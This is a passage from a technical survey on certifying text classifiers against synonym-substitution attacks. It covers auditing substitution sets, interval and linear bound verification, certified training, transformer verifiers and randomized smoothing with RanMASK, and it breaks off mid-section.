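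More recent results are still mixed. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that deletes words or replaces them with a language model's suggestions. Automatic scores were favourable, but human evaluators found that only 7% of the sampled texts kept their meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) reports much better results for 36 ways of disguising machine-written text. GPT-4o's average ratings for preserved meaning ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5, and three annotators who checked 300 pairs judged at least 92% fluent and faithful to the topic. However, staying on topic is a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning, because a film review can change from praise to complaint and still be about the same film.

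### Why automatic filters let bad replacements through

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news texts to find where the bad replacements come from. Only about 20% of the replacements were WordNet synonyms for the word's sense in the text, and 75% were synonyms for another sense. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", for instance, WordNet lists "commend", which fits, but also "urge", which belongs to a different sense.

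Counter-fitted neighbours did worse by this standard. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms with the right sense, 1.01 with the wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The other 27 or so had none of these relations to the word in WordNet. But WordNet is a strict test, nobody checked by hand how many of the 27 would be acceptable in context, and the certified benchmark uses only eight neighbours within a distance limit. Even so, *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), which presents an attack on large language models, overstates their quality by calling each counter-fitted neighbour a "previously vetted synonym".

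A stricter similarity threshold helps up to a point. Morris and colleagues found that judges agreed on average that meaning was preserved once the word vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and the sentence vectors one of at least 0.98. With these thresholds and a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. For vectors of length one,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

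so a distance limit of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875. If the limit applies to the squared distance, the cosine is 0.75, which is the figure that Morris and colleagues give for the attack of Alzantot and colleagues. On either reading, the lists are looser than the judges' standard.

Chiang and Lee show that such thresholds can miss changes in meaning. Cosine similarity separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing at separating them from wrong-sense synonyms. Sentence vectors did not reveal even antonyms, since replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. The grammar checker also missed most of the errors the researchers introduced, reporting 0.97 errors when an average of 4.37 verbs per text were in the wrong form.

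### Broader and narrower words in inference tasks

In SNLI, a replacement that seems harmless in one sentence can change how that sentence relates to the other sentence in the pair. The premise "A man is walking a dog" entails the hypothesis "A man is walking an animal". If the narrower word "poodle" replaces "animal", the hypothesis may or may not be true, so the label changes from entailment to neutral.

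*HELP* (2019), a dataset for this kind of reasoning, states that in most positions, replacing a specific word with a more general one produces a sentence that follows from the original, but that some words, such as "not", reverse the direction. For example, "dance" entails "move", whereas "not move" entails "not dance" (*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, 2020).

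Permitting only broader words in the hypothesis preserves entailment but can change contradiction and neutral labels. "A man is walking a cat" contradicts the premise about the dog, and "A man is walking a poodle" is neutral, but replacing "cat" or "poodle" with "animal" produces a sentence that the premise entails. The benchmark's builder could permit broader or narrower words depending on the label, but a user with an unlabelled pair would then not know which list of substitutions to certify.

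*Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018) swapped broader and narrower words in existing sentence pairs, which changed the correct label in about 42% of them. On those pairs, two of the three models tested were only 27% and 32% accurate. Synonym lists contain fewer pairs of broader and narrower words than a test designed around them, but nearest neighbours in a vector space don't indicate which word is broader.

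Jia and colleagues let only the hypothesis change, which limits the problem to one sentence but doesn't remove it. They justify their substitution lists with human judgments that Alzantot and colleagues collected, but those judgments were about film reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested only sentiment. The labels in the SNLI benchmark therefore have much weaker support than those in the IMDB benchmark. A single word also matters more in a nine-word hypothesis than in a long review.

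### The case against word swaps as a test

In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) argue that robustness to small changes around one text is a notion borrowed from images and poorly suited to language. Some of their objections concern regions of vector space, but two apply equally to lists of words. First, swapping words one for one cannot produce most paraphrases, so a classifier that is stable from "the movie was good" to "the film was nice" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". Second, automatically chosen neighbours are not guaranteed to keep the meaning that matters for the task.

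They propose semantic robustness instead. A linguistic rule R turns a text s into a collection of new texts that exhibit some phenomenon, such as negation, and each new text has its own correct label. Let p be the classifier's performance on the task, p′ its performance on the generated texts and τ a small tolerance. The classifier is semantically robust for R and s if

E[p′] ≥ p − τ

where E is the average over the generated texts. The rule may add words, remove them or reverse the label, as when "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was not good". An obstinate classifier fails this test.

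Small networks with about 90% accuracy on ordinary film-review sentences scored only 40% to 48% on negated ones. Training with interval bounds, the method behind many certificates, gave no consistent benefit. It lowered one type of network's accuracy on sentences with mixed sentiment from 47% to 29%, but raised another type's accuracy on negated sentences from 38% to 50%. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained these networks to withstand tiny changes to the word vectors, so the results are weak evidence about training on synonym lists. They do show that a network can be stable around a text without understanding negation.

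Their definition, however, gives up the guarantee, because an average over generated texts permits individual failures. With τ = 0.05, a classifier with perfect performance on the task may get 50 of 1,000 generated texts wrong and still pass, whereas a single wrong answer rules out a certificate. The narrowness they criticise also makes proof possible, since a verifier can enclose all combinations of words from finite lists fixed before the test begins. Nobody can write down every sentence that means the same as "the movie was good".

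The two approaches are more similar than the dispute suggests. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska generate their test sentences from templates, such as "This [genre] movie is not [intensifier] [negative word]", with a list of words for each slot and one label for the whole template. Each template defines a perturbation set of the kind in this benchmark, and a verifier could in principle certify it. A benchmark could therefore include negation and still offer proofs, as long as people write the templates and check their labels. The objection about neighbours that violate the task is more serious than the one about paraphrases, because it concerns whether the certified answer is right, not just how much the certificate covers.

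### How to audit a set

An audit should estimate how many individual replacements are invalid, how many complete variants have the wrong label, and how many test examples have at least one such variant. Random sampling will underestimate the last of these, q, because an example counts even if only one variant among 10³¹ has the wrong label. Work by Tramèr and colleagues on images of digits shows how much a deliberate search can add. Within the larger limit they set on changes to an image, a program produced images that people read as a different digit in 37% of attempts, and people editing by hand succeeded in 88%.

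1. **Draw the sample from the set itself.** Choose test examples at random before looking at any model's results. For each, draw some variants with a few changed words and some with every replaceable word changed. Add unaltered texts as controls, because people don't always agree with a dataset's labels.
2. **Look for the worst variant.** Give annotators the text with its lists and ask them to choose replacements that change the correct label. Show the result to other people, and count it only if a clear majority agrees on the new label. Tramèr and colleagues required more than 70%.
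3. **Ask for the label first.** Annotators should see the variant without the original, choose among the task's labels and have the option "cannot tell". For inference, they need definitions. The researchers behind *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) gave annotators a definition and five examples for each label.
4. **Then ask about meaning.** Show both texts with the changed words highlighted, and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Use several judges per item: in the study by Morris and colleagues, only about five of ten judges typically chose the most common answer.
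5. **Include questions with known answers.** Hauser and colleagues used "sofa" and "couch" as a pair that should pass and "good" and "bad" as one that should fail. In their first trial, many workers accepted "good" and "bad", apparently because both words fit the same sentences, and the instructions needed an explicit warning.

A language model can extend the audit to more variants if it first passes a comparison with human annotators on the same question. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a test that leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining ones about as well as that person does, with a tolerance ε. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applied the test to a different task with three annotators, 50 items and ε = 0.15,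 and one of the models passed by succeeding against two of the three annotators. Passing on one task doesn't qualify a model for another, so a benchmark on SNLI needs its own test.

The report should give each invalid share with its sample size, its uncertainty and the matching figure for the controls. Suppose annotators search 300 reviews and confirm a label-changing variant for 24. The estimate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 12%, and the true q may be higher because the search can miss variants. A classifier that agreed with readers on every text would then score about 92% at most, and the report should list that ceiling next to the certified accuracy.

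If the builder deletes the replacements that change the meaning, existing certificates remain valid, but the builder has to rerun the attack because some of the errors it found may have depended on the deleted words.

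## Certifying by bounding the network's outputs

Once the lists S(x, i) are fixed, a verifier has to prove that the classifier is right on every text they permit, without checking each one. It can do this by computing bounds on the network's output scores. If the bounds show that the correct class always scores higher than the others, no combination of replacements can change the answer. Jia et al. and Huang et al. both did this in 2019 with interval bound propagation (IBP), a method from image classification that keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network.

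### From word vectors to class scores

The network first converts each word w into a vector φ(w). For each position i, IBP then draws the smallest box around the vectors of the permitted words, with these limits for every coordinate j:

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i)

For a 100-word review with three options per word, this takes 300 vectors, although the perturbation set contains 3¹⁰⁰ texts.

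The network then computes new numbers from old ones, layer by layer, and IBP needs a rule for each type of operation. A linear layer computes a·z + b from its inputs z, with fixed weights a and a constant b. The result is largest when every positive weight multiplies an upper bound and every negative weight a lower bound. Jia and colleagues express this with a midpoint μ and a radius r:

μ = ½ a·(ℓ + u) + b

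r = ½ |a|·(u − ℓ)

Here |a| contains the absolute values of the weights, and the new interval runs from μ − r to μ + r. For example, if two inputs each lie between 0 and 1, their weights are 2 and −1, and b = 0, then μ is 0.5 and r is 1.5, so the output lies between −1 and 2.

Between linear layers, networks apply an activation function σ, such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Most activation functions never decrease as their input grows, so the new interval runs from σ(ℓ) to σ(u).

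LSTMs also multiply uncertain numbers by each other. The extremes of a product z₁z₂ occur where both factors are at one of their limits, so IBP computes four products and keeps the smallest and the largest:

ℓ₁ℓ₂, ℓ₁u₂, u₁ℓ₂, u₁u₂

The bounds of a dot product are the sums of the bounds of its terms.

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of item c is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all others are as low as possible:

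u = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)), summed over all j ≠ c

Swapping upper and lower bounds gives the smallest weight.

At the end, the network has an interval for the score of each class. The verifier certifies a text with correct label y if

ℓ_y > u_k for every other class k

If the last layer is linear, it is better to bound the difference between the two scores than to bound each score separately, because anything that raises both equally cancels out.

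The method is sound because each rule ensures that the interval contains every value the number can take on any permitted text. But the intervals also include combinations of values that no permitted text produces, and those can make a proof fail.

### How a correct classifier can fail the test

Suppose a text consists of one word with two options, whose vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier's score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, where a positive score means the correct class. Both options score 0.5, so the classifier is robust. But in the box, each coordinate can vary independently between 0 and 1. The box therefore contains (0, 0), which scores −0.5, so the verifier cannot certify the text.

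The proof works if the verifier draws the box one step later. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 1 for both words, so its interval is the single point 1, and the score is exactly 0.5. This is still sound because the verifier has computed the sum for each actual word. Jia and colleagues note that the verifier can draw the box after the network has processed each word separately, but must draw it before the network combines information from several words.

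They built their classifiers to exploit this. A trainable layer first transforms each word's GloVe vector, and the verifier draws the box around the transformed vectors:

φ(w) = ReLU(g(φ_pre(w)))

where φ_pre(w) is the original GloVe vector and g is a linear function learned in training. To test how much this matters, Jia and colleagues trained one version of their convolutional network (CNN, which applies the same filters to each short run of words) without the extra layer, and another with the layer but with the box drawn before it. Neither version exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the IMDB development data. The normal design reached 72.5%. A result of 52.2% is barely better than giving every review the same answer.

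Huang and colleagues used a different region with a similar advantage. They allow only a small number of word changes, δ, per sentence, whereas a box around every word allows all the words to change at once. They take the change that each single replacement makes to the sentence's vector and multiply it by δ, as Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni later did for programmable edits. The convex hull of the resulting points and the original sentence contains every sentence with up to δ replacements. The verifier computes the first linear layer's output at each of these points and takes the minimum and maximum, which also solves the example above. In their sentiment data, the synonym lists gave at most 49 single replacements per sentence, so there are few points to compute. For a long review in which every word may change, these points would be very far from any real word, so separate boxes work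 better.

Delaying the box doesn't help when precision is lost inside the network. Consider a score of

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1, for x between 0 and 1

The score is always 0.1. IBP gives both ReLUs the interval from 0 to 1. It therefore allows for the first being 0 while the second is 1, which is impossible because both have the same input. The resulting lower bound is 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9.

Large networks contain many partial cancellations like this, and IBP accounts for none of them. In the linear rule, the radius depends on |a|, so positive and negative weights both widen the interval. With 100 inputs of width 1 and weights of 0.1 or −0.1, the output interval has a width of 10, and several such layers in a row can make the bounds useless.

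### Certified training

Since the bounds depend on the weights, training can make them tighter. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of two losses for each training example:

(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (upper bound on the loss over the perturbation set)

The second loss comes from the same intervals as the certificate. Huang and colleagues compute it like the ordinary loss, but use the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others. Gradient-based training can handle every step of IBP, so it can adjust the weights to reduce the bound just as it reduces ordinary errors.

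At first, the intervals of an untrained network are so wide that the second loss gives little guidance. Jia and colleagues therefore start with small boxes and widen them during training. A factor ε sets how far each box extends from the original word:

ℓᵢⱼ ← φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ε · (φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ℓᵢⱼ)

uᵢⱼ ← φ(xᵢ)ⱼ + ε · (uᵢⱼ − φ(xᵢ)ⱼ)

At ε = 0, this is ordinary training. For the CNN, ε rises to 1 over 40 passes through the data, and κ rises from 0 to 0.8. Certificates always use the full box, ε = 1.

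Their tests of this schedule on 1,000 development reviews gave the following certified accuracies:

| Model | ε and κ both rise | ε rises, κ fixed | ε fixed, κ rises | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 68.8% | 69.8% | 46.6% | 66.3% |
| CNN | 72.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% | 65.3% |
| LSTM | 62.5% | 63.0% | 43.7% | 62.0% |

Widening the boxes gradually while keeping κ constant worked best for all three models (the CNN, the LSTM and the bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors and ignores their order). Compared with keeping both the box size and κ constant, it gained 9.2 percentage points for the CNN but only one point for the LSTM.

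Certified training tightens the bounds because it favours networks for which interval arithmetic only slightly overestimates the range of outputs. It penalises large weights on inputs with wide intervals, and pairs of large terms that cancel, since interval arithmetic adds their widths. It also moves the vectors of synonyms closer together. Jia and colleagues measured the size of the box around each word's neighbours, relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary. After certified training, the transformed vectors had smaller boxes than the GloVe vectors for 78.2% of words with neighbours, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training. The same verifier certified 0.1% of the test reviews for the ordinary CNN and 74.2% for the CNN with certified training.

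In Huang and colleagues' experiments, certified training made networks more robust, not just easier to prove robust. They could check this because their sets were small enough for a computer to test every variant. For a sentiment classifier that reads characters, with up to three typing errors per sentence, the exact robust accuracy was 10.3% after ordinary training, 25.8% after adversarial training and 73.1% after certified training. Adversarial training adds the errors found by an attack to the training data. For up to three synonym replacements, the differences were much smaller, with accuracies of 69.8%, 74.6% and 76.5% in the same order. The benefit of certified training was greatest where the set of variants was largest.

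Robust training makes the classifier less accurate. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for a CNN on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for a bag-of-words model on SNLI. The robust CNN reached only 86% on its own training data, less than the ordinary CNN achieved on new reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might help. Each pass through the training data also takes two to four times as long, but certifying 1,000 reviews took only five seconds.

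LSTMs were harder to certify, with a certified accuracy of 63.0% on the IMDB test reviews, probably because an interval can widen at every word they read. To test whether this widening rules out long-range memory altogether, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while every word in between could change to any word in the vocabulary. The verifier certified all 1,000 test sequences, but these had at most ten words, while a film review has hundreds.

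### Smaller boxes around synonyms

Certified training shrinks the boxes only indirectly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the word vectors specifically to shrink the boxes. They trace the certification condition back through the network to derive their training goal, which is to minimize the largest difference in any coordinate between a word and its synonyms.

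Taken alone, this goal would merge synonyms completely and, through chains of synonyms, even "good" and "terrible". Their loss, called the Embedding Interval Bound Constraint (EIBC), therefore also keeps unrelated words apart. For a word w, it is

D(w) − (average of min(d(w, v), α) over random non-synonyms v) + α

D(w) is the sum, over all coordinates, of the largest difference between w and any of its synonyms in that coordinate. The distance d(w, v) is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' coordinates. This distance is capped at α = 10, so pushing an unrelated word further away than that does not improve the training objective. Synonyms move closer together but, unlike merged words, can keep different vectors.

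With IBP training on a somewhat larger CNN, EIBC raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on Yelp reviews, and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. EIBC also reached 72.37% on IMDB without IBP training of the rest of the network, but Wang and colleagues had to stop this ordinary training after one pass through the data because certified accuracy falls if it continues. Later layers can evidently widen the intervals again even when the word vectors are well placed.

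The fair comparison for the 84.78% is the 76.73% from the same experiments, not the 74.2% of Jia and colleagues. Wang and colleagues describe the synonym lists as containing words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and in their table the CNN of Jia and colleagues reaches only 67.83%.

### Keeping track of shared causes

EIBC and certified training adapt the network to a crude verifier. Linear relaxation instead uses a verifier that tracks how the network's intermediate values depend on the input. It encloses each operation between two linear functions rather than two constants.

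In the second example, ReLU(x) equals x whenever x is between 0 and 1, so x is both its lower and its upper bound. Substituting it gives

x − x + 0.1 = 0.1

and the verifier recovers the exact score, because it cancels x before inserting any numbers.

The result is no longer exact if x can be anything from −1 to 1, because ReLU then has a bend. The tightest straight line above it on this range is (x + 1)/2, and any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. To find a lower bound for the score, the verifier uses the lower line for the first ReLU and the upper line for the second:

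αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.1

With α = 0 or α = 1, the minimum is −0.9, no better than IBP. With α = 0.5, x cancels and the bound is −0.4. Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the value that gives the best one. Even the best bound here doesn't prove that the score is positive.

For a whole network, the verifier usually starts from the final score and works backwards. At each operation, it replaces a number with its lower line if the number's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. This produces a linear function of the word vectors that is never greater than the real score. The verifier then finds the minimum of that function over the permitted inputs.

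Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, do this last step with the actual words instead of a box. Each word contributes a separate term to a linear function, so the worst replacement for one position doesn't depend on the others. This also solves the first example, since the verifier only has to compare (1, 0) and (0, 1). If at most δ words may change, the verifier goes through the text from left to right. Let g(i, j) be the lowest value for the first i words with j of them replaced, and let Wᵢ be the coefficients for word i:

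g(i, j) = min[ g(i − 1, j) + Wᵢ·φ(xᵢ), g(i − 1, j − 1) + min Wᵢ·φ(w) ]

where the inner minimum is over the replacements w for word i. The first option keeps the word and the second replaces it. Suppose that the linear bound is 0.55 for the original text, and that the worst replacements for its three words lower it by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If two words may change, the bound is 0.05 and the text is certified. If all three may change, it is −0.05 and the proof fails. IBP with a separate box for each word ignores any limit on the number of changes.

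Zonotopes are another way to keep track of dependence. A zonotope writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. With one unknown e, it describes the two words of the first example by

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e and x₂ = 0.5 − 0.5e

Their sum is exactly 1, so the score is 0.5. In the second example, x = 0.5 + 0.5e passes through both ReLUs unchanged and cancels. Linear layers introduce no error, but a nonlinear operation, such as a product or a ReLU whose input range crosses zero, adds a new unknown to cover the error.

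### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind BERT and current language models, are difficult for all these methods because of their attention layers. An attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each word. The dot product of one word's query with another's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The word's new vector is the weighted sum of all the values. If one input word is uncertain, the layer multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, and its output vectors at all positions are uncertain.

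Intervals fail here even with only two words. If both scores lie between 0 and 1, softmax gives each word a weight between 0.27 and 0.73. If both values are exactly 1, the weighted sum must be 1, because the weights add up to 1. But IBP treats the weights as independent and returns an interval from 0.54 to 1.46. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) removes this source of imprecision. It proves that for fixed values, the extremes of the weighted sum occur where every score is at one of its limits. After sorting the values, the verifier only needs to check about as many combinations as there are words.

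The first verifier for transformers came from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. Its main new element is a pair of linear bounds for a product xy:

xy ≥ ℓ_y x + ℓ_x y − ℓ_x ℓ_y

xy ≤ u_y x + ℓ_x y − ℓ_x u_y

The first bound follows from multiplying out (x − ℓ_x)(y − ℓ_y) ≥ 0, which holds because neither factor can be negative. The second bound follows in the same way from (x − ℓ_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0. For softmax, the verifier bounds the exponentials, their sum, its reciprocal and the final product in turn. It carries linear bounds forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest. On small models, this was about six times as fast as working backwards throughout, and the bounds were almost as tight.

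Shi and colleagues certified distances rather than synonym lists. They let one word's vector move anywhere within a given distance and searched for the largest distance at which the proof still succeeded. Their transformers had one to three layers, with vectors of 256 numbers in the attention layers. The table gives average Euclidean distances for ten Yelp sentences, and its last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the answer.

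| Layers | Certified with IBP | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

From one layer to three, the IBP distance shrinks by a factor of more than 400,000. Linear bounds certify much larger distances, but these also shrink with depth, from 48% of the distance to the nearest harmful word to 7%. The last column hardly changes, so the deeper models don't appear to be less robust, and the bounds are probably getting looser. On SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the percentage for linear bounds fell less, from 69% to 29%.

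Xu and colleagues went back to synonym lists, with up to six replaced words per sentence. Their software library, auto_LiRPA, derives linear bounds automatically for a given network, whereas researchers had previously worked them out by hand for each type. They tested an LSTM and a transformer on SST-2:

| Model and training | Verifier | Clean accuracy | Certified, one word | Certified, six words |
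|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | IBP | 84.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| LSTM, ordinary | linear bounds | 84.9% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM, certified | IBP | 79.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LSTM, certified | IBP, then linear bounds | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer, ordinary | IBP | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Transformer, ordinary | linear bounds | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| Transformer, certified | IBP | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
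| Transformer, certified | IBP, then linear bounds | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

The better verifier makes a large difference for the transformer with ordinary training, certifying 38.7% of sentences against six replacements. After certified training for six replacements, it adds less than one percentage point. A benchmark that only includes models with certified training will therefore show little difference between the two verifiers, but adding ordinary models will reveal one, at least for transformers. The IBP figures don't depend on the number of replaced words because the boxes always let every word change.

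*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) applied zonotopes to transformers and extended them to regions defined by a distance from the original vector, such as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. According to a comparison in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), this method is considerably faster than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but does not certify more.

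### Choosing the bound that suits the question

The linear bound for a product is not the only possible one. Another lower bound comes from the opposite corner of the range:

xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y

Shi and colleagues showed that the two lower bounds are equally tight on average over all x and y, and used the first. But which is better in a given case depends on what the network does with the product. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, the two lower bounds for xy are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. If the network goes on to compute xy + x + y, the true minimum is −1. The first bound gives −1, the second gives −5, and plain intervals give −3. If it computes xy − x − y instead, the true minimum is also −1, but the second bound is exact and the first gives −5. A badly chosen linear bound can thus be worse than an interval. This may partly explain why linear bounds certified nothing on the ordinary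 LSTM, which also multiplies uncertain numbers.

Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid. Huang, Wei and colleagues gave each product its own weight and adjusted all the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the final score. A second family of bounds they tried was usually less effective. They used the same set-up as Shi and colleagues, with up to three layers and one word vector allowed to vary. For three layers, the average certified Euclidean distance rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. Checking one distance took up to 100 seconds instead of 21.

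The paper's introduction says that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot, but the experiments support a weaker claim. The new bounds certified a larger distance in more than 85% of cases, with an average gain in Euclidean distance of between 0.5% and 9%. The paper omits tests with more than three moving words because the certified distances would become too small to compare the methods. The synonym benchmark, by contrast, allows every word in a long review to change.

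Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrived at the same weighted averages by another route. The larger of the two lower bounds, L₁ and L₂, is always the better one, and it can be written as

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁)

Choosing between the bounds then becomes the familiar problem of finding a good line αx below a ReLU. A fast version of the method picks α = 0 or α = 1 by a simple rule, while a slow version searches for the best values between 0 and 1.

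Deeper models benefited more from the new method. With one layer, it performed about as well as Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, in the most favourable cases, the slow version certified distances about 3.6 times as large as theirs, and the fast version about 1.8 times. On a six-layer SST model, finding the largest certified distance took an average of 974 seconds with the slow version, 13 with the fast version and 11 with Shi and colleagues' method.

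The largest text classifiers certified in this way as of 2026 appear to be these six-layer transformers, which use vectors of 512 numbers, and TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. By a rough count, the six-layer models have nine million weights in their attention and feed-forward layers. The smaller standard version of BERT has about nine times as many. Shi and colleagues excluded BERT from their 2020 work because they considered it too difficult to verify tightly.

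The certificates for these models also cover much less than those for the small CNNs. They cover changes to only one word's vector, and only up to a limit on the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this region may contain few meaningful words. They suggest combining their verifier with boxes drawn around actual replacements, but they don't test this.

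## Certifying by voting over random copies

Bounding a network's outputs requires its weights and a rule for every operation, and the method has not yet scaled to models the size of BERT. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by treating the classifier as a black box. It makes many random copies of a text, for instance by hiding some words, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to the result of this vote, not to the classifier's label for the original text.

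Let f be the base classifier, and let p_c(x) be the probability that f gives class c to a random copy of the text x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the largest vote share p_c(x). A certificate must show that the correct class also wins the vote on every variant x′. Since f can be any function, the proof can rely only on the copies. If x and x′ usually produce the same copies, f usually gives the same answers, and the vote shares can't differ by much. Because the proof doesn't depend on how f works, anyone who can query a model can certify a vote over its answers, even if its weights are secret.

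### The guarantee from hiding words

RanMASK, the method of Zeng and colleagues, keeps s of a text's n words, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. Suppose an attacker changes d words in any way. If none of the changed words is among the s that stay visible, the copy of the variant is identical to the copy of the original, so f gives both the same label. There are C(n, s) ways to choose the visible words, and C(n − d, s) of them avoid every changed position. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is therefore

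Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

In the worst case, f labels all these copies correctly for the original and wrongly for the variant. The correct class then loses a share Δ of the votes, the most it can lose. If its share was above 0.5 + Δ, it keeps its majority. With more than two classes, a lead of more than 2Δ over every rival is also enough for it to win, because it can lose Δ while a rival gains Δ.

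The table gives Δ for a text of 20 words.

| Changed words | 2 words visible | 5 words visible | 14 words visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.997 |

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one has at least 80% of the votes. With two words visible, three changes leave its share at 0.80 − 0.28 = 0.52 or more, which is still a majority, so the certificate covers three words. Four changes could reduce it to 0.43. With 14 words visible, a single change could reduce even a unanimous vote to 0.30, so no text can be certified against even one change.

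A single changed word is visible in a fraction s/n of the copies. In a two-class task, certifying against even one changed word therefore requires hiding more than half of the text. The base classifier has to classify these masked copies, so Zeng and colleagues train it on masked texts. Their classifier for AG News, a collection of short news texts in four topics, used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It was 96.2% accurate with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% accurate with 90% hidden. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, accuracy was 92.4% with 20% hidden, 81.4% with 80% hidden and 49.6% with 90% hidden, which is no better than guessing.

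Sentiment is difficult for every choice of s because it can depend on a single word, such as "love" in an otherwise neutral sentence. Most votes are based on little evidence if most copies hide that word, but an attacker who changes it can control the majority if most copies show it.

### From a sample of votes to a certificate

The 20-word text with two visible words has only 190 possible copies, so the vote can be calculated exactly by classifying them all. A 230-word review with 23 visible words has more than 10³¹ possible copies, so the verifier has to estimate the vote from a random sample. It uses a small sample to find the leading class and a larger, fresh one to estimate that class's share, because reusing the first sample would bias the estimate towards whichever class happened to do well in it.

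The usual estimate is the Clopper-Pearson lower bound. If k of N copies receive the correct label, the bound is the true share of correct votes at which k or more would occur with probability α, usually 5%. When 90% of the copies receive the correct label, the bound is about 0.84 for 100 copies, 0.88 for 1,000 and 0.89 for 5,000. In the example with two visible words, certifying four changes requires a bound above 0.868, so a 90% vote is enough to certify three changes with 100 copies and four with 1,000.

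A two-class verifier abstains if the lower bound is not above one half. *CluCERT* describes a further check, which abstains when a statistical test does not establish which of the two leading classes is ahead.

The 5% applies to each text separately, so a large test set may include some wrong certificates. Dividing α by the number of texts gives 95% confidence that all the certificates are valid. With 1,000 texts and 5,000 copies of each, this lowers the bound for a 90% vote only from about 0.89 to 0.88.

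Sampling takes a lot of computation. RanMASK uses 1,000 copies of each text to choose a class and 5,000 to certify it, so 1,000 texts require six million classifier calls. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) used 5,000 copies per text and estimate that certification on five datasets took 250 hours on an A100 GPU. Interval bound propagation, by comparison, certified 1,000 reviews in five seconds. Sampling also adds computation after certification, because every ordinary prediction needs a vote.

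A certificate describes the exact vote over all possible copies, which nobody computes for long texts. In the example with three changed words, the correct class is guaranteed only 52% of the exact vote. At that share, a classifier that samples 100 copies would return the wrong answer roughly a third of the time, without contradicting the certificate. A deployed system needs to either sample more copies or abstain when the vote is close. An attack on a voting classifier also has to account for this sampling noise.

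### An estimated factor in RanMASK

The worst case behind Δ is pessimistic, because the base classifier may already be wrong on some of the copies that show a changed word. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply Δ by a factor β, the probability that f labels a copy of the original text correctly given that at least one of the changed positions is visible. Their theorem is

p_y(x) − p_y(x′) ≤ β · Δ

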